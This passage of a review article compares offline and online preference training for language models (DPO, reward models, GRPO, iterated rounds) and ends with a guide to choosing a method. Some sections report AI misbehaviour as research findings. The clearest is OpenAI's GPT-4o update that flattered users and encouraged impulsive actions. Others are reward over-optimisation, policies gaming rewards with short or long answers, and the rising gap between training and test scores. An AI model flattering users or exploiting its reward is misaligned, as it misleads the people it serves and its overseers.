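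The argument that the simpler function needs less data, even when the two networks are the same size, relies on the common observation that training large neural networks tends to find simple functions and needs fewer examples to do so. A few hundred pairs about stains may be enough to find the rule about hot water, even though a huge number of policies fit the same pairs equally well. Offline DPO chooses among all of these policies, while online training considers only policies that are optimal for some simple reward. Swamy and colleagues prove that, if the search for the policy is exact, online training reaches the same result as DPO would if it could choose only from that smaller set. They know of no practical way to restrict DPO to that set directly.

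This would explain how fresh samples can help without new human labels. The reward model narrows down the policies that are consistent with the existing labels, even though it adds no evidence about human preferences.

Summaries seem easier to judge than to write. When Swamy and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of several summaries, a model much smaller than the policy did nearly as well as one of the same size, and a much larger one did no better. They also designed two tasks where their explanation predicts that online training will lose its advantage.

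In one experiment, the model had to summarise each post in two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. An online round after DPO improved the win rate by only about one point on 6,000 posts. In the other, the reward was ROUGE-L, which scores how many words a summary shares, in order, with one human summary. A judge that computes this score has to contain the human summaries, and anyone who has them can copy them out. An online round brought no gain, but a second pass of offline DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy could still improve.

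Both predictions were correct, but other explanations also fit the results. Twenty-five two-word summaries of one post probably include many duplicates, so the best and worst may hardly differ. With ROUGE-L, a reward model cannot predict the wording of an unseen human summary, so its rankings are probably poor. Poor rankings would remove the benefit of fresh samples under almost any theory.

The theory also predicts that the advantage of online training should disappear with unlimited preference data, because the pairs alone would then determine the best policy. Swamy and colleagues trained on different fractions of the dataset and found that the advantage stayed roughly constant, at 10 to 12 points. They infer that even the full dataset is far too small to determine a good summariser. That may be right, but a constant advantage is not evidence that it would eventually disappear, so the prediction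 remains open.

### How well do implicit rewards rank new responses?

The explanation depends on reward models being more accurate than implicit rewards learned from the same pairs. Lin, Seto and colleagues measured this earlier in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024). They trained both kinds of reward on one of three sets of judged conversations, using three chat models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, and tested whether each ranked the preferred response above the rejected one.

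The reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of comparisons on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and in over 90% on pairs from other datasets. Across five out-of-distribution settings, the implicit reward was 3 percentage points less accurate on average and 7 at most. Lin and colleagues also tested new prompts and new responses separately. For new prompts, they trained on judgements of Reddit summaries and tested on judgements of news summaries. For new responses, they kept the prompts and had a different model write the replies. The implicit reward was less accurate in both tests, though they ran these only on the smallest model.

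Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, attribute the difference to the implicit reward's greater dependence on surface wording. Their analysis, like Im and Li's, fixes the network's internal representations and trains only the last layer. A reward model scores a reply by multiplying its representation of the whole reply by a single list of weights. Raising the score of "blot it gently" therefore also raises the score of "dab it softly" if the network represents the two replies similarly. An implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Raising the probability of "blot" can lower that of "dab", because the two words compete for the same place in the sentence.

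In the simplest case, each reply is a single token. The DPO loss then depends only on the difference between the scores of the two tokens in a pair, so training leaves the vectors of all other tokens unchanged. Two tokens that appeared in no training pair keep equal implicit rewards, and accuracy on them stays at 50% however long training runs. A reward model can still rank them correctly if its representations are well organised. Im and Li's guarantee for new prompts does not contradict this result because it covers only responses that appeared in training.

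Razin and colleagues confirmed the effect with longer replies. They trained four small models to prefer agreement to disagreement with a statement, using four phrasings of each, then tested them on paraphrases. The reward models ranked every paraphrase correctly, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time. This is far below chance, so training had taught them to rank most paraphrases the wrong way round. The networks' representations could change during training, so the theory's simplifying assumption that they are fixed was not responsible.

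The results were more mixed with real preference data. The table gives the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on | Tested on | Reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | the same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
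| Mathematics | held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | another mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

The reward model did better than the implicit reward when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same, but the implicit reward was ten points more accurate when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code. Razin and colleagues leave the explanation to later work.

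Lin and colleagues found the opposite when they changed the domain from Reddit to news, perhaps because news summaries are much closer to Reddit summaries than code is to chat. Neither kind of reward is reliably better on prompts from a new domain. The in-domain results also differ, although both studies trained on UltraFeedback. Lin and colleagues found roughly equal accuracy on held-out pairs across their three datasets, while Razin and colleagues found a gap of more than ten points. The models differed, so the size of the gap may depend on the model and how it is trained.

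### What the two papers disagree about

Swamy et al. and Razin et al. agree that separate reward models are often more accurate than implicit rewards, but disagree about why. Swamy et al. argue that an implicit reward ranks responses less accurately because it has to encode a whole policy, which is more complicated to learn than how to rank responses. Razin et al. answer that an implicit reward can rank responses very well even if its network doesn't learn to write good ones.

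Their proof uses the fact that an implicit reward measures a change in probability. Suppose that every correct response must score at least $\delta$ more than every incorrect one. This is possible even if the total probability of correct responses grows by a factor of no more than

$$\exp(\delta/\beta)$$

When $\delta = \beta$, the factor is about 2.7. If the reference model solves a problem once in a billion attempts, the trained policy could rank all solutions perfectly and still solve it fewer than three times in a billion.

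Razin and colleagues tested this on the task of finding a Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking such a route is believed to be far easier than finding one. They trained a one-billion-parameter model to prefer valid routes to invalid ones. On new networks, its implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for a separate reward model. But the model produced no valid routes, even for the networks in its training data.

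The dispute is therefore only about ranking accuracy. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why online training produces better policies than DPO. Their experiment gives an extreme example: a DPO-style model that judges responses accurately but generates bad ones. Fresh samples would not have helped that model, because none would have contained a valid route to reinforce.

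Their theorem proves that a model can have an accurate implicit reward and still write poorly, but not that training will find such a reward as easily as it finds a separate reward model. The Hamiltonian experiment supports the claim about training for one artificial task.

The ROUGE-L result fits both accounts. If a reward depends on exact wording, a reward model gains nothing from being less sensitive to wording. The two-word summaries fit the wording account less well, because summaries of new posts need words that the training pairs lack, so the implicit reward should do worse. Measuring the ranking accuracy of both kinds of reward on that task would help decide between the accounts.

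### Moving the reward model's judgements into offline training

If a better judge is what matters, offline training might benefit from one without any new responses. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, tested this with a method called DP3O. They train a reward model on the preference pairs and use it to estimate, for each of the same pairs, the probability $\hat p$ that a judge would choose the recorded winner. DPO then trains towards the target

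$$t=\alpha+(1-\alpha)\,\hat p$$

instead of towards certainty. With $\alpha$ at 1, this is ordinary DPO, and with $\alpha$ at 0, the policy learns only from the reward model's estimates.

Suppose one judge preferred blotting to the dry cleaner, and the reward model assigns that choice a probability of 73%. With $\alpha$ at 0, the loss is lowest when the gap in implicit reward is one point, and a larger gap raises it. The method therefore sets a finite target for the gap, as IPO does, but a separate one for each pair.

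Zhang and colleagues compared it with offline and iterative DPO on conversations from HH-RLHF. A larger model supplied the preference labels and judged the results. In some runs, they randomly flipped a share of the labels. The table gives the average win rate against the SFT model and against the preferred responses in the dataset.

| Method | Original labels | 30% flipped | 45% flipped | Training time (hours) |
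|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 0.92 |
| DP3O | 68.0 | 59.6 | 39.9 | 1.55 |
| Iterative DPO, three rounds | 72.7 | 54.4 | 11.3 | 2.67 |

With the original labels, DP3O closed about half the gap between offline and iterative DPO and took 42% less time than iterative training. Iterative DPO still led DP3O by nearly five points, though Zhang and colleagues call the two methods comparable. Better labels for old responses therefore explain a good part of the advantage here, and the new responses probably explain much of the rest. The set-up favours the reward model, because the simulated judge follows the Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes.

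The benefit of fresh samples depends heavily on the reward model that ranks them. With 45% of the labels flipped, the reward model had little to learn from, and iterative DPO produced a much worse policy than offline training did. Iterative DPO treats the reward model's ranking as certain in each round. DP3O is less affected because it uses the reward model's probabilities, which are near 50% when the model is uncertain and so barely change the policy.

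Another test connects these results to over-fitting. When trained on randomly flipped labels, the implicit reward memorised all of them, while a reward model with the same underlying network and training stayed at chance. One likely reason is that, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the policy's output layer has 50,000 times as many parameters as the reward model's. This suggests a second answer to the information puzzle, which is that some of the information lost by passing the pairs through a reward model is noise that DPO would otherwise memorise for each prompt.

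Distillation also helped somewhat outside the preference data, where it reduced but did not prevent a loss of accuracy in mathematics. Zhang and colleagues trained two larger models on UltraFeedback and tested them on the GSM8K problems. Ordinary DPO lowered the accuracy of Llama-3-8B from 46.3% to 38.7%, while DP3O lowered it to 43.3%. For Mistral-7B, accuracy fell from 28.1% to 21.8% with DPO and to 23.5% with DP3O.

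### Prompts that nobody has labelled

A reward model can also score responses to prompts that appear in no preference pair. If developers have judgements about wine stains on wool but none about ink stains on linen, offline DPO has to rely on what carries over from wine to ink. Online training can sample replies about ink, score them and train on that prompt directly. This may be the most useful property of a reward model for anyone who wants a policy to do well on new prompts. It moves the problem of generalisation from the policy to the reward model, which has to score advice about ink correctly without having been trained on any.

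*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) describes this practice on a large scale. The researchers trained policies with PPO on 1.25 million prompts, each with a reference response, and built that dataset without human annotators. They did not test whether fewer prompts would have worked as well.

A DPO policy can in principle label new responses itself, using its implicit reward. Rafailov and colleagues left open whether this would make good use of unlabelled prompts. Lin and colleagues tried it with a 2-billion-parameter chat model. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy on UltraFeedback, then ran two rounds of iterative DPO on a different set of prompts, using either the reward model or the implicit reward to label the responses. They measured performance by length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval.

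| Judge of the new responses | Before DPO | After offline DPO | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 5.88 | 10.09 | 13.56 | 13.86 |
| Implicit reward | 5.88 | 10.09 | 11.02 | 11.13 |

Self-labelling added one point, and the separate reward model added nearly four. Both judges had learned from the same pairs, so the comparison is good evidence that the quality of the judge matters. It does not show how much the new prompts helped, because Lin and colleagues did not repeat the rounds on the old prompts.

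Swamy and colleagues isolated the effect of extra samples by adding the posts from the SFT stage to their online round, with the reward model ranking the summaries as before. This nearly tripled the training data, but the win rate barely changed. They ran this test to check whether extra samples make the search for a good policy easier, and took the result as evidence against that idea.

The result supports a narrower conclusion about generalisation. The added posts came from Reddit, as did the 93,000 prompts already in use and the test posts, and the policy had already learned to imitate human summaries of the added posts. It may therefore have had little left to learn from more prompts of this kind. Tong and colleagues' image experiments started with far fewer prompts, and tripling the number improved DPO's performance on a different benchmark but not GRPO's.

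Unlabelled prompts should help most in a new domain, but the evidence for this is limited. *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025) states that methods such as DPO often generalise less well than reward-model training on "out-of-preference data", but it cites other studies for this and does not test it. Karouzos and colleagues trained policies with PPO and GRPO on prompts from the target domain, but their reward model had learned from synthetic preferences in the same domain. A direct test would use a reward model trained only on the old domain, train one policy on old-domain prompts and another on new-domain prompts for the same number of updates, and have an independent judge score both on the new domain.

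Such a test could easily fail because of the reward model. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, reward models trained on chat ranked only 62% of pairs about mathematics and code correctly, and those trained on mathematics did no better than chance on chat and code. Training on new prompts with such an inaccurate reward model risks the kind of collapse Zhang and colleagues saw with noisy labels. Checking the reward model against a few hundred human judgements from the new domain would be enough to reveal the problem before training.

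## How often must samples be refreshed, and when do further rounds stop helping?

Fully online training is slow because sampling and training have to wait for each other. In direct tests, DPO did nearly as well when samples were refreshed every 10 updates as when they were refreshed at every update. On mathematics, every 100 updates was frequent enough. Further rounds usually bring smaller gains, and with a small set of training prompts they can lower performance on new prompts.

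### From every update to none

Lanchantin and colleagues started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, and varied the number of updates between refreshes. For mathematics, they took about 260,000 problems with known answers from the NuminaMath collection and set aside 1,980 for testing. They also used two outside tests, Math500 and AMC23. The table gives the percentage of correct answers over 50 attempts at each problem.

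| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 |
| DPO, refresh every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 |
| DPO, refresh at every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 |
| GRPO, refresh at every update | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 |

Offline DPO achieved about half the improvement of online DPO. Among the runs with refreshes, the interval made no consistent difference.

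For chat, Lanchantin and colleagues trained the policy on the 1,000 user prompts described earlier and tested it on different prompts, taken from the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard benchmarks. The scores are percentage win rates according to two AI judges.

| Training | AlpacaEval: GPT-4 | AlpacaEval: GPT-4o | Arena-Hard: GPT-4 | Arena-Hard: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 27.3 | 32.0 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
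| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 39.4 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refresh every 10 updates | 81.6 | 61.1 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, refresh every 5 updates | 78.7 | 58.5 | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, refresh at every update | 83.1 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO, refresh at every update | 75.2 | 59.1 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

(The original table appears to have the headings of the two middle columns swapped. The order here agrees with the other results that Lanchantin and colleagues report.)

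Fresh samples therefore helped a great deal on new requests, even though training used each of the 1,000 prompts about 48 times. In three of the four columns, refreshing every 10 updates lowered the score by less than two points compared with refreshing at every update. In the fourth, it lowered the score by seven points, well outside the margins of error, so the two schedules are not quite equivalent.

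In the maths DPO runs with refreshes, Lanchantin and colleagues replaced the reference model whenever they refreshed the sampling model, whereas offline DPO kept the original reference. Some of the gain may therefore come from the newer reference. The chat runs all kept the original reference, so they are better evidence of the effect of fresh samples.

An interval of 100 updates worked for maths but was too unstable for chat, probably in part because there were far fewer chat prompts. With 64 problems per update, 100 maths updates use 6,400 problems, or about 2.5% of the collection. With 32 requests per update, 32 chat updates use every prompt, so the policy would go through the full set three times before a refresh. The chat runs also used a $\beta$ one tenth as large, which lets the policy move further in the same number of updates. A suitable interval therefore probably depends on how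 often prompts repeat and how fast the policy moves.

Less frequent refreshes also save time, because many machines can generate the next batch of responses in parallel. *Faster, More Efficient RLHF through Off-Policy Asynchronous Learning* takes this further with a method that generates new samples while the policy trains on earlier ones.

Even sampling at every update did not protect skills that the reward did not measure. Online DPO on chat alone lowered the Math500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. Online DPO on maths alone raised the AlpacaEval score, as judged by GPT-4o, only from 32.0 to 36.2. Training on both kinds of prompt together gave 57.3 on Math500 and 65.6 on AlpacaEval. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained on one kind after the other, the order affected the results. Chat followed by maths gave 54.7 on Math500 and 71.9 on AlpacaEval, while maths followed by chat gave 33.3 and 78.8.

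### How runs with fresh samples go wrong

Lanchantin and colleagues saw their most dramatic failure in maths training, when they kept the original reference model. The policy's answers became extremely short and the validation score fell. Early in training, short answers were more likely to be correct than long ones, so the policy may have learned to write short answers rather than to solve the problems. Replacing the reference model at each refresh prevented the collapse.

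In chat training, the policy's responses grew longer because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses. To counter this, Lanchantin and colleagues chose the saved version of the model with the best reward after correcting for length.

In every maths run with refreshes, under both DPO and GRPO, the policy also became much more certain of each next token, which reduces the variety of its answers. Offline DPO showed no such change, but the measurement used responses from the unchanged starting model, so it could not have detected one. Adding a reward for uncertainty did not reliably solve the problem.

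DPO runs also sometimes diverged suddenly. This became less common after raising a small constant in the optimiser that prevents large updates when the gradient is close to zero. Adding an imitation loss did not help, because the preferred responses were not losing much probability. The loss did help in the offline experiments by Razin and colleagues, where the preferred responses were losing a lot of probability.

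### How long do old judgements last?

Training on old preference judgements can help for a while and then become harmful. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 to summarise Reddit posts, and tracked offline and online DPO for 12,000 updates. In online DPO, the model wrote two new summaries at every update, and a much larger version of PaLM 2 chose the better one.

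Offline DPO had the higher win rate at first, but its win rate dropped sharply after about 3,500 updates. Online DPO's win rate kept rising and overtook it at around 4,000. Each update used 128 pairs, so if the offline data were the usual 93,000 or so human comparisons, the drop came after nearly five passes through the data. A developer who compared the methods after 3,000 updates would have picked offline DPO, but by 10,000 its win rate was far below its peak.

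Human raters compared the best version of online DPO with the best version of offline DPO, so training for too long does not explain the result. On summaries, they preferred the online version in 64% of comparisons and the offline version in 8%, with the rest ties. The figures were 59% and 20% for helpful conversations, and 60% and 4% for harmless ones. Online training improved IPO and SLiC just as much.

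However, the labels changed along with the source of the responses, since offline training used human labels and online training used labels from a large language model. If the model's labels were more consistent, online DPO would have had an advantage even without fresh samples. Guo and colleagues therefore measure the combined value of new responses and new AI judgements. Tang and colleagues used the same comparisons for both kinds of training, so their results are cleaner evidence for the value of new responses alone.

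### Further rounds with a reliable checker

In mathematics and programming, a computer can check answers, so a policy has few reward errors to exploit. It can still over-fit, and *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this after only one or two rounds.

Their method, ReST-EM, is iterated RWR with weights of 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest. In each round, a PaLM 2 model generates 32 solutions to every maths problem or 64 to every programming problem. The researchers keep at most 10 correct solutions per problem, so that easy problems don't dominate the data, and train the original model on them. The trained model then generates the solutions for the next round.

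In practice, later rounds help because a better policy solves problems on which the previous one found no solution. If the first round produced its ideal policy, which gives only correct answers, a second round of removing incorrect answers would change nothing.

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. In 32 attempts, it has a 28% chance of producing at least one correct solution. If the first round of training raises its success rate to 5%, that chance rises to 81% for the next 32 attempts. Giving the original model 96 attempts instead would raise the chance only to 62%.

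Results on MATH, a set of competition problems, fit this account. One round of training on three times the usual number of solutions from the original model gave 40.3% accuracy on test problems, while two ordinary rounds gave 41% and three gave 41.9%. These differences are small, and Singh and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs. In another test, training on 4,000 problems gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which they attributed to random variation.

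Performance on the training problems rose with every round. On new MATH problems, most of the gain came in the first round. On APPS, the programming set, the test score fell in the second round, as did the score on HumanEval, a separate programming benchmark. Singh and colleagues suspect over-fitting, since APPS had only 2,342 training problems compared with 7,500 for MATH. The reward still came from a program that checked each solution, so the widening gap between training and test scores looks like over-fitting rather than over-optimisation.

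Further rounds are thus most likely to help when there are many prompts and the policy still fails on a good share of them. A developer can check whether they are helping by scoring the policy on new prompts after each round, since its score on training prompts can keep rising after the benefit has stopped.

The model each round starts from also matters. Singh and colleagues compared restarting from the original model with continuing from the latest one. The two did about equally well on APPS, but restarting did much better on HumanEval.

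### Further rounds with fresh labels

Further rounds with a learned reward model also risk over-optimisation. Fresh labels can reduce that risk by correcting the reward model on the responses the policy now produces.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested this over four rounds. In each round, the latest policy wrote pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and a 7-billion-parameter gold judge labelled the pairs. The researchers then trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model, optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it with PPO, and scored the policy on 2,000 new prompts.

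Over-optimisation weakened with each round. In the first round, the gold score collapsed and turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the fourth, it stayed positive at similar divergences, and the reward model's scores were much closer to the gold judge's. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained in the fourth.

Training the reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. By the fourth round this meant 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so part of the benefit comes from having more data. But a reward model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons also did much better than the first reward model, which was trained on the same number. This is good evidence that labels on the current policy's responses are more useful than labels on the starting model's.

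Larger systems may not improve by as much. Wolf and colleagues began with only 1,000 comparisons, about half of what reward models in the earlier OpenAI study needed to do clearly better than chance. A developer who starts with 100,000 good comparisons has less to gain from another thousand.

Restarting the policy from the SFT model in every round was again the safest choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the latest policy instead, it over-optimised in the second round and never recovered, even though they kept adding new labels to the reward model's training data. Starting from a mixture of old and new parameters gave steady improvement on average, but the worst runs still did not recover. Restarting discards the earlier policies' progress along with any over-optimisation, but keeps the labels collected on their samples.

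Fresh labels help only if they measure what the developer wants. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. An earlier account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The update did well in standard evaluations and in a small user trial that relied partly on the same kind of ratings. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update and began withdrawing it three days after completing the release.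 More ratings of this kind would have reinforced the problem, because the users giving them often liked the flattery.

### When both responses are good

DPO learns from the difference between two responses, which tends to shrink as the policy improves. This may be why a second round helped RWR but not DPO in the video study by Furuta and colleagues, who blame unreliable labels. Under the Bradley–Terry model, judges choose the better response 88% of the time if the two differ by two reward points, but only 55% of the time if they differ by 0.2. In the second case, the 45% of labels that favour the worse response cancel most of the others, and the average push towards the better response at the start of training is about an eighth as strong as for the two-point pair.

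RWR doesn't depend on such comparisons, because it imitates both videos if a judge accepts both.

With a right-or-wrong reward, pairs disappear as the policy improves, because each pair needs a correct and an incorrect answer. A policy that solves a problem half the time will produce both in 99% of groups of eight answers. This falls to 57% at a success rate of 90%, and to 8% at a success rate of 99%. Problems that are far too hard also provide no pairs. In the mixed maths and chat run, Lanchantin and colleagues had to skip about half of the maths problems in each batch. The loss of variety they observed probably makes this worse, since a policy that answers in much the same way each time rarely produces both correct and incorrect answers.

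Several ways of choosing pairs should delay the stall, although Furuta and colleagues did not try them. The simplest is to sample more responses per prompt and pair the best with the worst. This increases the difference between the two responses but can also select for the reward model's biases. Tong and colleagues suspected this when DPO got worse with 16 images per prompt. Using more pairs from the same group is less promising. When Lanchantin and colleagues paired every correct answer with every incorrect one, the policy did no better than with a single random pair.

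Another approach is to leave out near-ties. In *WPO*, Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4-turbo score six responses to each prompt. They accepted only high-scoring responses as winners, required the loser to score at least one point lower, and dropped prompts that had no such pair. This loses some prompt variety. When they restored the missing prompts using older pairs, a Llama-3 model's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 45.8% to 48.6%.

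New or harder prompts address the cause more directly, because the policy still makes mistakes on them. A developer could sample a few responses to each candidate prompt and keep the prompts on which the policy sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.

### Can old responses replace new ones?

Another view is that offline training does badly because it uses old responses poorly, and that using them better could make constant resampling unnecessary. Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) make the strongest claim of this kind in *Humanline*. They start from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under uncertainty in which people overestimate the chance of extreme outcomes. They argue that training should follow the probabilities people perceive, that online samples come closer to these than old data do, and that the clipping in PPO and GRPO reproduces part of people's bias.

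The method changes DPO, KTO or GRPO in two ways. Every few updates, it replaces the reference model with a copy of the policy from one update earlier. Before computing the loss, it also limits the ratio of each token's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48.

On chat tasks, online training of Llama-3-8B-Instruct achieved win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training. With a replaced reference model and clipping, training on the old data matched online training for all three methods, and for GRPO it was also more than six times as fast. Replacing the reference model accounted for most of the improvement, but fully matching online training also required clipping.

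The result affects how to interpret the maths experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, because their runs with refreshes also had newer reference models. It may also affect how to interpret the finding by Tang and colleagues that the pairs from an online run lose most of their value when shuffled. Repeating that experiment with a regularly updated reference model would show whether the order of the pairs still matters.

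Liu and colleagues also ran a maths test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Sampling 64 times as many responses every 64 updates made ordinary GRPO significantly worse, but with their changes the model solved 59.3% of test problems, the same as with sampling at every update. This shows that training can work with long intervals between samples, though it still needed new ones. They had to replace the reference model less often here, every 12 to 24 updates, because replacing it at every update made the reward collapse.

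The experiments support the two changes better than they support the psychological explanation for them. Correct answers in mathematics do not depend on how people perceive probability, although Liu and colleagues suggest that human language might connect the two. DPO's formula offers a simpler explanation. When the reference is only one update old, the implicit rewards stay close to zero, so the factor that scales each update stays near 0.5. Old pairs then keep their full influence instead of losing it as the policy fits them. This can speed up learning, but the DPO loss no longer limits how far the policy moves in total from the original model, which could lead to over-fitting or over-optimisation in longer runs.

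The method also needs suitable old data. Using the quarter of responses least probable under the starting model gave significantly worse results than using the rest. Liu and colleagues describe the match with online training as a pattern they observed, and they offer no guarantee that it will hold.

WPO, the method from Zhou and colleagues, instead gives more weight to old pairs that the current policy might have produced itself. The weight of a pair is the product of the weights of its two responses, each of which is

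$$w(x,y)=\exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_{v}\pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response, $y_t$ is its $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before that, and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the policy. Suppose the policy always gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the denominator is 0.54. A response made up only of the most likely tokens has a weight of 1.30, and one made up only of the least likely has a weight of 0.19. A pair of responses of the first kind therefore counts 49 times as much as a pair of the second kind.

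The next table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, averaged over five runs for DPO and WPO. The old pairs came from other models. The hybrid data combined responses from the starting model and GPT-4-turbo.

| Training | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 9.5 | 26.0 |
| DPO on old pairs | 20.6 | 28.2 |
| WPO on old pairs | 24.4 | 33.8 |
| DPO on hybrid data | 37.9 | 44.2 |
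| WPO on hybrid data | 42.0 | 45.8 |

Reweighting helped in every case, but changing the data helped more. The size of the data effect is hard to interpret because GPT-4-turbo wrote some of the hybrid responses, labelled all of them, and wrote the answers the policy had to beat in the test. Zhou and colleagues call the starting model's responses "on-policy", but they sampled them only once, before training, so even the hybrid runs were offline in the sense used here.

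Over five passes through the old pairs, DPO's performance fell sharply after the second pass, while WPO's remained steady. But WPO did not protect other skills. On the GSM8K maths problems, Llama-3's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 74.7% with DPO on old pairs and to 72.0% with WPO. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WPO can still fall short of training on the policy's own responses.

That gap depends on the model. For Mistral-7B, pairs from other models worked slightly better than pairs from the starting model, but the reverse was true for Llama-3. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the poorer quality of Mistral's own responses. Sun, Li and colleagues also report in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that samples from the current policy are not always the best data for DPO.

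If a developer can refresh only one response in each pair, it should probably be the rejected one. Zhou and colleagues got nearly the full benefit of WPO by weighting pairs by the probability of the rejected response alone, while weighting by the preferred response alone usually did worse than ordinary DPO. Lowering the probability of a mistake is useful only if the policy might make that mistake, but a good response from a stronger model can teach the policy something it would not have found by itself.

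## Which method suits which demand for generalisation?

The choice depends on how much the prompts used in deployment will differ from the training prompts and how far the developer can trust the reward.

| Demand | Try first | Strength of the evidence | Choose differently if |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of known prompts | Offline DPO | Weak: people rated DPO and RWR about equally on such prompts | sampling is cheap and the scorer accurate: train online |
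| New prompts of the same kind | DPO with regular fresh samples, ranked by a reward model | Fairly strong: two studies kept the DPO loss and found gains on new prompts | the reward model ranks badly or sampling costs too much: offline DPO on more prompts |
| A new domain | SFT on examples from both domains, then DPO | Moderate: large gains on two models, but in one task | only prompts are available: online training on them with a reward model tested in that domain |
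| Any of these, with an unreliable reward | Repair the reward, then offline DPO with softened labels and early stopping | Moderate for random errors, weak for consistent biases | people can judge new responses in every round: iterative training |

### From known prompts to new domains

If a shop's website only answers 200 set questions about laundry, its developers may not need to fine-tune a model. They could sample 50 answers to each question, have someone pick the best, and store it. Fine-tuning makes more sense if the model has to produce a different response each time, as with pictures. Furuta and colleagues recommend RWR for a fixed set of prompts, but their human raters had no clear favourite between RWR and DPO on those prompts, and neither method led by more than 2.4 points with any reward. DPO is the safer first choice because it did better on new prompts with all five rewards,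 and users may eventually ask a question outside the fixed set.

On new prompts of the same kind as those used in training, DPO on fresh samples beat offline DPO by about six points on summaries in Swamy and colleagues' study, and by more than 20 on three of the four chat scores in Lanchantin and colleagues' study. But offline DPO beat GRPO on familiar kinds of image prompt when Tong and colleagues gave both the same computing time, so offline DPO can be the better choice when computing time is limited.

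A developer who has to stay offline should prioritise adding new prompts. Im and Li's simplified model suggested this, and *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on an open training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI, supports it. The researchers started from 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts with four responses each. They enlarged the dataset to 180,000 and then 383,000 pairs by pairing the same responses in more ways. The largest version gave about the same average score as the smallest, and scores on mathematics, reading and chat fell slightly. Adding pairs with new prompts improved several scores. The re-paired datasets contained no new responses, however, so more responses to the old prompts might still have helped.

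For a new domain, the choice of method depends on what data the developer has from that domain. If the developer has example responses, the first step is SFT on both the original and new domains. In the study by Karouzos and colleagues, this raised the news score after DPO by 10 points on Llama and 25 on OLMo. An AI judge produced all of these scores, and the cookery questions showed no comparable gain. A developer who has prompts but no responses can check a reward model in the new domain, then use it to score sampled replies.

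Without any data from the new domain, DPO and GRPO did about equally well on news, so the choice can be based on cost. Tasks with a strict output format, such as the loudspeaker settings, are an exception, where GRPO was far more reliable.

### When the reward is unreliable

Fresh samples can still help when the reward is imperfect. Tang and colleagues found that online training reached a higher peak than offline training even with a flawed reward model. Offline training does better only when the errors are severe. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, iterative DPO still beat offline DPO with 30% of the labels flipped, and lost only with 45% flipped. Softened labels did best at both noise levels, but the only evidence for them is this one study, which used a simulated judge.

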